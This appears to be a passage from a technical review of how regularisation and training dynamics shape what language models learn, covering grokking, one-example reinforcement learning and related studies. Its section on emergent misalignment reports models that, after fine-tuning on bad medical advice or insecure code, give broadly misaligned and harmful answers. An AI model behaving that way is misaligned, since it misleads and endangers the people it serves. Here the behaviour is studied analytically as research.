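Singh and colleagues (2023) ran some of the few experiments in which a penalty changed the strategy a transformer ended up with, not only how long it took to reach it. Their small transformers saw a series of labelled images and then had to label another image. They could find the right label in the series, which is in-context learning, or recall it from training, because each image kept the same label throughout training.

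In-context learning faded even without a penalty on large weights, while the training loss kept falling, so regularisation isn't needed to explain the fading. The penalty matters only for explaining why the ability lasted longer in other cases. The training data repeated the same items, as in modular addition.

Singh and colleagues later found, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), that the two circuits cooperate as well as compete. The strategy that replaces in-context learning recalls labels from the weights but still uses the series of examples to narrow them down. The two strategies also share parts of their circuits, and in-context learning appears early only because the slower strategy helps to build the shared parts. The researchers found a version of the task in which in-context learning lasts, so the choice of data can have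 the same effect as a penalty. A penalty that favours one circuit may also favour the shared parts that its rival needs, which makes its effect harder to predict from how heavily it penalises each circuit alone.

### Local grokking in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in real pretraining, using ten evenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each of its layers contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

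They had to redefine both memorisation and generalisation. A training passage counted as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, so that 20–25% of the passages in each area would qualify before the end of training. For generalisation, they measured how well each checkpoint answered benchmark questions in the same area.

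This is a very loose definition of memorising. Li and colleagues varied the loss threshold between 1.5 and 2.0 nats per token in one area to check that its exact value didn't matter. At those values the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 14–22%, whereas the modular addition network gets nearly every training example right. They also acknowledge that, because OLMoE sees most text only once, a passage's loss can settle before the model has trained on it. Most people would call a low loss on unseen text generalisation.

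Across the model as a whole, they didn't find the toy pattern, in which most training data is memorised together and most test performance jumps together later. They claim instead that grokking is "local". To show this, they grouped training passages by the checkpoint at which each counted as memorised, and benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly with at most one later error. They then matched the groups one to one so that the paired texts were as similar as possible overall. The pairs they show are from mathematics, and in each one the loss on the training passages levels off before accuracy on the questions jumps.

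The jumps follow largely from how the groups were formed. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model learns 100 more of them at each of ten checkpoints. Its overall accuracy rises in a straight line. But if the questions are grouped by the checkpoint at which the model learned them, each group's accuracy jumps at that checkpoint. The flat training loss also follows from the definition of memorisation, since only passages whose loss has stopped changing count as memorised.

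The definitions don't guarantee that the jump comes after the plateau, so the order is the real finding, but it has an ordinary explanation. Solving a mathematics problem is much harder than assigning a probability of 14–22% to the correct next token of a mathematical web page, so a model that improves steadily at both should reach the problem-solving standard later. Textual similarity between a group of passages and the questions paired with it also doesn't show that the passages taught the model to answer those questions.

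### Shared paths through the experts

Li and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model that don't show up in the loss. Nanda and colleagues had measured the growth of a known algorithm, but noted that larger models would need measures that don't depend on the task. The choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model provides one. For each passage, Li and colleagues listed the most heavily used experts in each layer, and called this list the passage's pathway. They measured the difference between two pathways by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. A second measure compares the experts a passage uses in neighbouring layers.

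After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the passages' pathways became more alike and changed more smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers changed most, while in the last layer the pathways became less alike. Pathways for passages from different areas, such as mathematics and code, showed no steady trend. This is good evidence that training keeps reorganising the model while its loss on these passages hardly changes.

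Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations mostly above 0.9. These correlations are less impressive than they look because they use at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun to rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. Li and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound that depends on how complex the routing is, but the proof assumes a fixed router, so it can't explain why the routing became simpler.

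The comparison between areas is their only check on regularisation. They reason that regularisation, or the methods that spread work evenly over the experts, would make all pathways more alike, including those of passages from different areas. But a uniform penalty on the weights needn't affect all passages equally. In modular addition, for example, weight decay shrinks every weight in the same way but still favours one circuit over another. The check therefore neither supports a regularisation explanation nor rules one out.

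### Seen and unseen phrases

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to this study in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. First, Li and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint with LoRA before testing it, so the apparent effects of pretraining may partly come from the fine-tuning. Second, Li and colleagues defined grokking by the training loss alone, without comparing examples the model had seen with similar ones it hadn't.

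Li and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They trained a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 55 million parameters, and tested it without fine-tuning. Its pathways changed in the same way and again correlated with benchmark accuracy. This supports the pathway measures but not the delayed jumps in OLMoE. The second objection is more serious because the toy phenomenon is a gap between seen and unseen examples of the same task.

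Muckatira and colleagues built such a comparison from BLiMP, a collection of nearly identical sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. For each sentence, they identified the shortest phrase that shows whether it is grammatical. For "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", the phrases are "Paula references" and "Paula reference". They counted a pair as seen if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

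They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. Their main measure is the lag, in steps, between accuracy reaching 80% on seen pairs and reaching 80% on unseen pairs. The table gives this lag for three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

| Set of sentence pairs | Example of the contrast | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
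|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | this sketch / this sketches | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | same rule, other pairs | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | Paula references / Paula reference | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | the students perform / the student perform | 300, 900, 80% not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
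| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

To test whether such lags could arise by chance, they randomly reassigned the pairs to two groups of the same sizes 1,000 times and measured the lag each time. They counted a lag as significant if fewer than 5% of the random splits produced one at least as long. In most runs, hardly any of the random splits did.

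They began with 67 sets of sentence pairs and kept the six that suited the method and that the models learned neither too early nor too late. They then dropped the one set without a lag, so the paper's headline figure of five out of five is partly the result of selection. Five out of six is the fairer count. This is still a clear majority, so the lag seems to be real in these models.

### Gradual learning predicts a lag too

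Accuracy on unseen pairs can lag behind accuracy on seen pairs without a late switch from one circuit to another. Suppose both improve steadily by 4 percentage points every 100 steps, with the seen pairs always 16 points ahead. The seen pairs then reach 80% accuracy 400 steps before the unseen pairs. During those 400 steps, the model keeps improving on the unseen pairs and doesn't fit the seen pairs perfectly.

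The detailed results look more like this than like modular addition. On the first set of determiners and nouns, the grammatical sentence's average log-probability advantage rose from −0.82 at step 400 to 0.23 at step 500, 0.57 at step 600 and 3.12 at the end. The training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and was still 4.00 at step 2,000. Unlike networks that grok, the models were therefore far from fitting their training data when the lag occurred.

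Ordinary learning should also make a model do better on phrases it has seen. "This sketch" is a common combination of words, and learning common combinations lowers the loss on new text, so even one-pass training favours learning them. The general rule that "this" goes with singular nouns may take longer to learn because the model has to learn which nouns are singular.

The random splits can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the seen phrases contain more common words. A model learns more about common words early in training, so it would probably do better on pairs that contain them even if the exact phrase had not appeared in its training text. Randomly reassigning the pairs removes the difference in word frequency along with the difference in exposure. A better test would compare seen and unseen phrases whose words are equally common, or delete a random half of the phrases from the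 training text. The definition of a seen phrase is also imprecise, because a phrase that first appears at step 1,900 counts as seen from the beginning.

Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking but acknowledge that it lacks the long gap seen in the toy runs. The comparison is fair as long as it isn't taken to imply the same cause. The 35-million-parameter model also reached 80% on unseen pairs sooner than the 130-million-parameter model for most sets. The researchers suggest that its smaller capacity may have forced it to find general patterns earlier, but the larger model had half the learning rate, which could explain the difference by itself.

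### What the pretraining studies can show about weight decay

Neither pretraining study compared runs with different amounts of weight decay. Li and colleagues couldn't vary it in OLMoE, because they analysed checkpoints from a single finished run, and they didn't vary it in their smaller model. Muckatira and colleagues don't report a value for the weight decay coefficient λ.

| Study | Same data many times | Near-perfect fit | Enlarged starting weights | Varied weight decay |
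|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Omnigrok* | Yes | Yes | Yes, for real data | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for real data | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Muckatira and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

All the studies that varied weight decay trained on repeated data until the network fitted it. The only evidence from one-pass pretraining is curves.

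In the grammar experiments, weight decay almost certainly acted too slowly to clear away a memorising circuit before most of the transitions. The 60-million-parameter model had a peak learning rate of 0.001. If λ was 0.1, the cumulative decay over all 2,000 steps was at most 0.2, so a weight with no gradient would have kept at least 82% of its size. By about step 1,000, when most of the transitions had happened, it would have kept at least 90%. A regularisation explanation of these lags would need a much larger λ or some implicit bias.

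The same argument doesn't apply to OLMoE, which trained for far longer, so weight decay could have contributed to the change in its pathways. Testing this would take a second pretraining run with different weight decay but the same effective learning rate. The 55-million-parameter model needed only 50,000 steps, so researchers could run the same test on it with much less compute.

Muckatira and colleagues found internal changes that hint at the opposite of simplification. For each sentence pair, they subtracted the model's final activations on the ungrammatical sentence from those on the grammatical one. These differences were spread over more independent directions after the model had generalised than early in training. The comparison uses activations, not weights, so the result is compatible with weight decay pushing attention layers towards low rank. It shows that a model can become more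 general without its representation of a rule becoming more compact.

Lv and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens and argued that the ability to copy earlier text develops in a way that resembles grokking. However, circuits that copy text lower the loss on almost any text, so they don't need a regulariser to grow.

### The toy algorithm in language models

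The closest match between toy networks and large language models is how they add. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent numbers partly as waves of different frequencies, much as the modular addition network does. The models use low-frequency waves to approximate the size of the answer, mainly in the feed-forward layers, and high-frequency waves to work out details such as whether it is odd or even, mainly in the attention layers.

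Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar structure in three medium-sized language models. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles for its remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, as the toy network does by turning the hand of a dial. Changing the helix inside a model changed its answers, so the helix plays a part in producing them.

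This is a success for the toy work. Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm in a single-layer network trained on an artificial task, which led researchers to look for a related algorithm in models trained on ordinary text, and they found one. This finding is evidence of what the models learned, but not of why they learned it.

Unlike the toy network, a language model is trained on sums, dates and prices in a huge number of combinations, most of them rare, so a method that works for new combinations directly lowers its loss. The circles' periods, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, suit decimal numbers, which suggests that the models adapted to the way people write numbers.

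Zhou and colleagues found further evidence that the training data matters. Models trained on addition alone, from random starting weights, used only the slow waves and were less accurate. Giving such a model the token embeddings of a pretrained one restored its accuracy. So pretraining on varied text supplied the useful representation of numbers. Neither study tested whether it would have done so without weight decay.

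## Regularisation in short post-training runs

One post-training experiment looks more like grokking than anything in the pretraining studies. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a single mathematics problem. The model soon solved that problem nearly every time, and its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied two-step facts.)

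### One problem, two thousand steps

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The problem asks how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. An answer of 12.8 earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. At each step, the model wrote 1,024 answers in groups of eight. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with its group's average, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

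Training on a single problem, about a sail, raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 75.2%. Accuracy on the sail problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but the average score on six sets of test problems rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. Late in the run, the model's answers to the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish containing a correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable.

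To find out whether this was grokking, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the training procedure. The full procedure combined a policy-gradient loss, which uses the rewards, with weight decay (λ = 0.01), a KL penalty (β = 0.001), and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied answers. The table gives each run's best percentage on MATH500 and on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder problems.

| Policy gradient | Weight decay | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
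|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Tripled | 73.6 | 15.4 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 65.4 | 7.1 |
| No | No | No | Yes | 63.4 | 8.8 |

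They conclude that the improvement comes mostly from the policy-gradient loss and so differs from grokking, which depends heavily on weight decay. The first claim is sound, but the comparison with grokking is weaker because weight decay could barely affect the weights in any of these runs. The learning rate was 0.000001 and each step included eight updates, so the cumulative decay over 2,000 steps was 0.00016. The modular addition network had undergone about 60,000 times as much decay by the time it generalised.

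Weight decay may have had no effect. At these settings, it multiplies each weight by 0.99999999 at every update. The software stored the weights as 32-bit numbers, and at that precision 0.99999999 rounds to 1. If weight decay had no effect, the runs that scored 71.8 and 71.4 used the same procedure, and the difference between them is chance.

The ablation therefore rules out weight decay as the cause of this improvement, but it can't show what a meaningful amount of decay would do. It also can't rule out implicit bias, because every run kept the same optimiser and starting model.

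One regulariser, the entropy bonus, did seem to matter. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO calculates its updates. If all eight answers in a group are right, each one's reward equals the average and the policy gradient is zero. If one is wrong, GRPO gives it a weight of about −2.6 and each right answer a weight of about 0.4. The entropy bonus encourages variety, which causes occasional mistakes, and these keep the policy gradient from falling to zero. The toy explanation depends on a regulariser that favours simpler solutions, which the entropy bonus doesn't do.

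Wang and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, that the sail problem itself acts as an implicit regulariser. In their explanation, the policy gradient discourages new ways of reasoning that make the model fail this problem, which it has already solved.

The timing of the improvement doesn't look much like grokking either. MATH500 requires the model to put its final answer in a box, and the model learned to do this early in the run.

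| Step | MATH500 score | Answers with a box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 60% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 84% |
| 60 | 69.8% | 97% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 97% |
| 1,300 | 72.2% | 97% |
| 1,860 | 74.0% | 94% |

Almost 90% of the gain came in the first 60 steps, so there was no long plateau before the model generalised. Much of the gain came from better formatting. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer with a readable final result, right or wrong, the MATH500 score still reached 65.4%. Before training, up to about 40% of the model's answers ended in repetition, which could prevent it from giving a final result.

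The Qwen model could already do much of the mathematics. Putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt, with no training, raised its score to 59.0%. Training on the sail problem raised the average over the six sets by 17.4 points for Qwen but only 1.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which comes from another family and rarely repeats itself. The large effect therefore depends partly on Qwen's starting point, and treating it as typical of reinforcement learning would be a mistake.

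### Why narrow training produces broad misalignment

A more detailed regularisation explanation concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task misbehaves more broadly. Cundy studied this in models trained on insecure code. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked why the model doesn't learn only the narrow task.

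Researchers fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't separate the two behaviours. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. They had to dilute the bad advice 1:12 to eliminate the broad misalignment, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

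Adding a KL penalty finally produced a narrow solution. While the model trained on bad medical advice, the penalty discouraged it from changing its answers in other fields. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of add-on at the model's 24th layer. One was a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations. The others were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. They made three comparisons:

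- They multiplied each add-on by a range of constants and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution typically reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm, and that loss was also lower than the narrow solution's.
- They replaced part of each add-on with noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
- They removed the KL penalty from the narrow solution and continued training. It turned into the general solution.

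They conclude that training tends towards the general solution because it is more efficient and more stable. They call a solution efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small norm, which is close to what Varma and colleagues call circuit efficiency.

But the general solution also has a lower training loss, so ordinary training would favour it without any regulariser. The weak claim, which concerns solutions with equal training loss, and the strong claim, which concerns accepting a higher loss, therefore do not apply here. The lower loss also explains why the model returns to the general solution after the KL penalty is removed.

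The comparison also puts the narrow solution at a disadvantage. It was trained to minimise a KL penalty as well as the loss on the medical data, so we would expect its loss on that data to be somewhat higher. A fairer test would be to search for narrow solutions that fit the data equally well.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that was less broadly misaligned than another despite a lower training loss. The largest such difference shrank as they collected more test answers, so it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This supports the view that the general solution simply fits the training data better, although the schedules may all have led to the same kind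 of solution and missed others.

### Small norm as cause or by-product

A commenter on the post found it surprising that a generally misaligned model fits bad medical advice better than a model misaligned only on medical questions. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model sometimes fails to detect that a question is medical. Such failures can add a lot to the loss, which heavily penalises giving a very low probability to the training answer.

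Suppose the general model always gives the next word of the bad advice a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. The narrow model gives that word 60% in 95 cases out of 100 and 0.1% in the other five, when it misses the medical context. Its average probability is higher, at 57%, but so is its average loss, at 0.83 nats. The commenter replied that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so it is unclear why they would fail this way. The researchers hadn't measured these failures.

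Even if a small norm is associated with the general solution, weight decay is unlikely to be the reason. One pass over 6,000 examples in batches of 16 takes 375 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, weight decay would shrink the weights by only about 0.04% in total.

Gradient descent can produce a small norm without any decay. Let g and n be the distances that training has moved an add-on in a general and a narrow direction, and suppose that the general direction improves the fit twice as fast:

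loss = (1 − 2g − n)²

Every step of gradient descent changes g twice as much as n. Training starts from zero and ends at g = 0.4 and n = 0.2, where the loss is zero and the general direction supplies 80% of the fit. The purely narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 1, also has zero loss. Training reaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm, although the loss does not penalise the norm. The steep slope in the general direction explains both the small norm and why that direction supplies most of the fit.

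If fine-tuning works similarly, the small norm is a by-product of how the chat model already represents misalignment. Researchers could test whether norm has its own effect by fine-tuning with several strengths of weight decay, for long enough that the decay accumulates, and then comparing models with the same training loss. Turner, Soligo and colleagues leave open why pretraining produces such an efficient representation of misalignment.

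These experiments also measure only the add-on's norm, which is zero for the original chat model. A small norm therefore means that the weights changed little, not that the network is simple. It doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour either. The general solution had about twice the narrow solution's KL divergence from the chat model, on both medical and general questions. A penalty on the add-on's norm would favour the general solution, while a penalty on KL divergence would favour the narrow one.

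The narrow solution is an example of the strong claim holding in a large language model, because a regulariser raised the model's loss on its medical training data. But the researchers aimed the penalty directly at the behaviour they wanted to prevent, and the most effective coefficient for the steering vector was one million. The example shows that a regulariser can produce a solution with higher training loss, but it doesn't show that regularisers do this at ordinary settings.

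Repeating a tiny dataset could also produce narrow misalignment, with about four unique examples for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 adapter. This resembles the memorisation that small training sets favour in modular addition, but the models trained this way gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

A penalty may have no single general solution to favour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful when a prompt's activations in the original model were closer to those of the training prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice roughly halved the rate of misalignment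 on average. In one test, the researchers took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the medical model more misaligned.

These results suggest that the breadth of the misalignment depends on the training data, so an efficiency result for medical advice may not hold for insecure code. The measurements are fairly noisy, since the automated judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.60. Confounds are another reason for caution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to quickly realign a misaligned model, but differences in the length of the training answers largely explained the effect. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still an open question why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly.

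### What keeps a short run close to its start

Weight decay has little effect in these runs. Other constraints matter a lot, and the most basic is the small number of steps. Adam could move a weight by about 0.016 over the 16,000 updates of the one-problem run if every update pushed it in the same direction, but by only about 0.0001 if the directions were random.

For plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, stopping after T steps with learning rate η has roughly the same effect as penalising the squared distance from the starting weights with strength 1/(ηT). Dividing the weight decay coefficient λ by this strength gives ηλT, the cumulative decay. By this rough measure, when the cumulative decay is 0.00016, stopping early pulls the weights towards their starting values about 6,000 times as strongly as weight decay pulls them towards zero. Adam doesn't follow this formula exactly, but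 the difference between the two pulls is too large for that to matter much.

LoRA adapters also restrict the change, by limiting its rank. Full fine-tuning can change all 25 million weights in a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix independently. A rank-32 adapter for the same matrix has 320,000 weights and can change what the matrix does in at most 32 directions. The change in those directions can still be large, so a low rank doesn't guarantee that the model will behave like the original. Emergent misalignment occurs even with a single rank-1 adapter. Weight decay also has a different effect with LoRA, because shrinking the adapter's weights to zero restores the original model.

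The KL penalty acts on outputs and has a precise effect. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and runs until it converges, the final probability of an answer y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its starting probability and R(y) is its reward. Take the chatbot that refuses some medical questions, and suppose it started out refusing a particular question half the time. If a refusal earns ΔR less reward than a complete answer, training multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(−ΔR/β).

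| KL coefficient β | Refusals left if each loses a reward of 1 | Refusals left if each loses 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 47.5% |
| 0.001 | practically none | 0.005% |

With β = 0.1, the penalty preserves a habit that lowers reward by almost nothing, but not one that lowers it by a full unit. With β = 0.001, as in the one-problem run, it preserves hardly any habit that noticeably lowers reward, if training converges.

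### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning can stay close to the starting model without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the KL coefficient and weight decay set to zero. Other values of weight decay made no significant difference. At similar performance on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than the fine-tuned one.

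They attribute this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just generated. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10%, and gets it wrong the other 30%. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, the model will use A 86% of the time and B 14%. This earns the full reward with a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use B would teach the model to use B every time, which also earns the full reward but has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats.

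Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the full-reward solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible models that neural networks don't generally satisfy, so Shenfeld and colleagues offer the result as an explanation of a tendency, not a guarantee.

Their experiments support the explanation. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO did, so punishing wrong answers doesn't explain GRPO's low forgetting. In a small image-classification task, they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training answers are from the model's own,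 and reinforcement learning is one way to keep them close.

In the same small task, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure, but in the language models KL divergence explained 71%. Both results suggest that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, which is another problem for explanations based on norm.

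Shenfeld and colleagues also checked other researchers' reports that reinforcement learning tends to change only a few weights. The pattern came from training in bfloat16, which rounded many small updates to zero. The pattern disappeared in float32, and performance stayed the same.

The bias they describe has the form of the weak claim, since it determines which of several solutions with equal reward training reaches. Like the KL penalty, short runs and adapters, it favours solutions close to the starting model, not simpler ones.

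### Explaining a behaviour that costs reward

The chatbot loses reward each time it refuses a medical question, but it still refuses a few after training. Regularisation may explain this, but the refusals may also be left over from before this training or tied to something the training rewards.

An inherited behaviour can survive even if regularisation penalises it heavily, because on-policy training learns only from answers the model gives. Suppose the model answers a question completely once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise refuses. In a group of eight answers, there is a 99.2% chance that all eight are refusals, in which case they get the same reward and the policy gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained on one problem at a time. For two of the problems, the model almost never produced the expected answer, and training on them reached MATH500 scores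 of only 54% and 45%, compared with at least 64% for every other problem they list.

The effect is different when a behaviour is tied to a rewarded one. Suppose the model is also rewarded for refusing to help with poisons, and has a single tendency to refuse any question about doses. If the training data contains ten questions about poisons for each ordinary medical one, the reward gained by refusing the poison questions far exceeds the reward lost by refusing the medical ones. Emergent misalignment is similar, because training rewards bad medical advice and the broader misbehaviour comes with it.

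The regulariser could be the KL penalty or weight decay, and these lead to different predictions. The table assumes full fine-tuning without an adapter.

| Explanation | Longer run | Lower KL coefficient | More weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited and not yet removed | Refusals fade, if the model sometimes answers completely | They fade slightly faster | Little change |
| Tied to a rewarded behaviour | They persist, or grow along with that behaviour | They may grow | Little change |
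| Preserved by the KL penalty | They level off above zero | They fall to a lower level | Little change |
| Favoured by weight decay | They become more common as decay accumulates | Little change | They become more common sooner |

The KL explanation is the easiest to test because it makes numerical predictions. Suppose refusals of a question fell from 50% to 5% and then stopped falling, and that each refusal loses a reward of 1. For the KL penalty to explain the plateau, its coefficient β would have to be about 0.34. Doubling β should then raise refusals to about 19%, and halving it should lower them to about 0.3%. If the run actually used a β of 0.001, the penalty doesn't explain why refusals stopped falling at 5%.

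Weight decay is much harder to test in a short run. At the learning rate and length of the one-problem run, a cumulative decay of 1 would require a λ of about 60. Decay that strong would probably damage much of what the model learned in pretraining, so a change in its refusals would be hard to interpret. With an adapter, the prediction can reverse, because more decay pulls the model back towards its starting point and so should preserve inherited refusals, however complicated they are.

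Two simpler checks should come first. One is to measure how often the model refused before this stage of training. If it rarely did, neither inheritance nor the KL penalty can explain the refusals, since the penalty discourages new behaviour. The other is to remove the questions about poisons from the training data. Refusals that depend on a tie should then decline, while purely inherited ones should fade at about the same rate as before.

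Lengthening the run can also degrade the model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama's test performance started to fall before step 200 in almost every set-up. If refusals disappear because the model can no longer write a sensible answer, we learn little about why it refused.

Han and colleagues found that weight decay in pretraining affects what a model learns from later fine-tuning, so more than one explanation can be true. A refusal that persists because reinforcement learning failed to remove it could still be partly due to the earlier decay. Testing this would require two models pretrained with different amounts of decay and then given the same post-training, because changing λ only in the final stage wouldn't reveal the effect.
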